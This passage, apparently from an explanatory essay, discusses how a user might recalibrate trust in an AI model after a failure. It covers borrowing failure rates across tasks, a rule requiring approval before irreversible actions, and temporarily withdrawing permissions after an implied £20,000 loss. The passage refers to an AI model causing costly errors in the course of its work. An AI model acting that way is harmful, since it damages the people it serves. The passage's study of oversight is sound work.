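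Another objection is that s is a guess. Statisticians face the same difficulty, and *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) says how much to borrow has been an open question since the power prior first appeared. The guess hardly matters for a task with a long record. Any value between 0.1 and 0.6 puts the new failure rate for coding between 5.1% and 5.6%. She can therefore use 0 if the other task can't share the cause, 1 if it certainly does, and 0.5 if she doesn't know. These rough values are less precise when the record is short. With only ten coding results, 0.5 gives a failure rate of 9.5% and 0.1 gives 5.9%. In that case she would do better to test the assistant on a few coding jobs that could expose the same fault.

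Separate rules for every task can also become a burden. Of the 21 engineers whom Shukla and colleagues surveyed, 11 preferred an agent to check in only at key milestones. A single rule, "ask me before doing anything I can't undo", guards against the worst losses with few interruptions. It doesn't protect against a mistake in an editable document that a user then relies on, such as a wrong figure she copies into her tax return. It also depends on the software recognizing which actions are irreversible.

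Withdrawing trust from every task has serious drawbacks, as the coding example showed, but it can make sense for a short time while the cause is unknown. She can still let the assistant draft, research and write code on copies while she investigates, and then restore its other permissions wherever the cause doesn't apply. This slows down some work that was safe all along. If three days of it cost her £60 in extra effort, the precaution is worthwhile as long as there is more than a 0.3% chance that it prevents another £20,000 loss.
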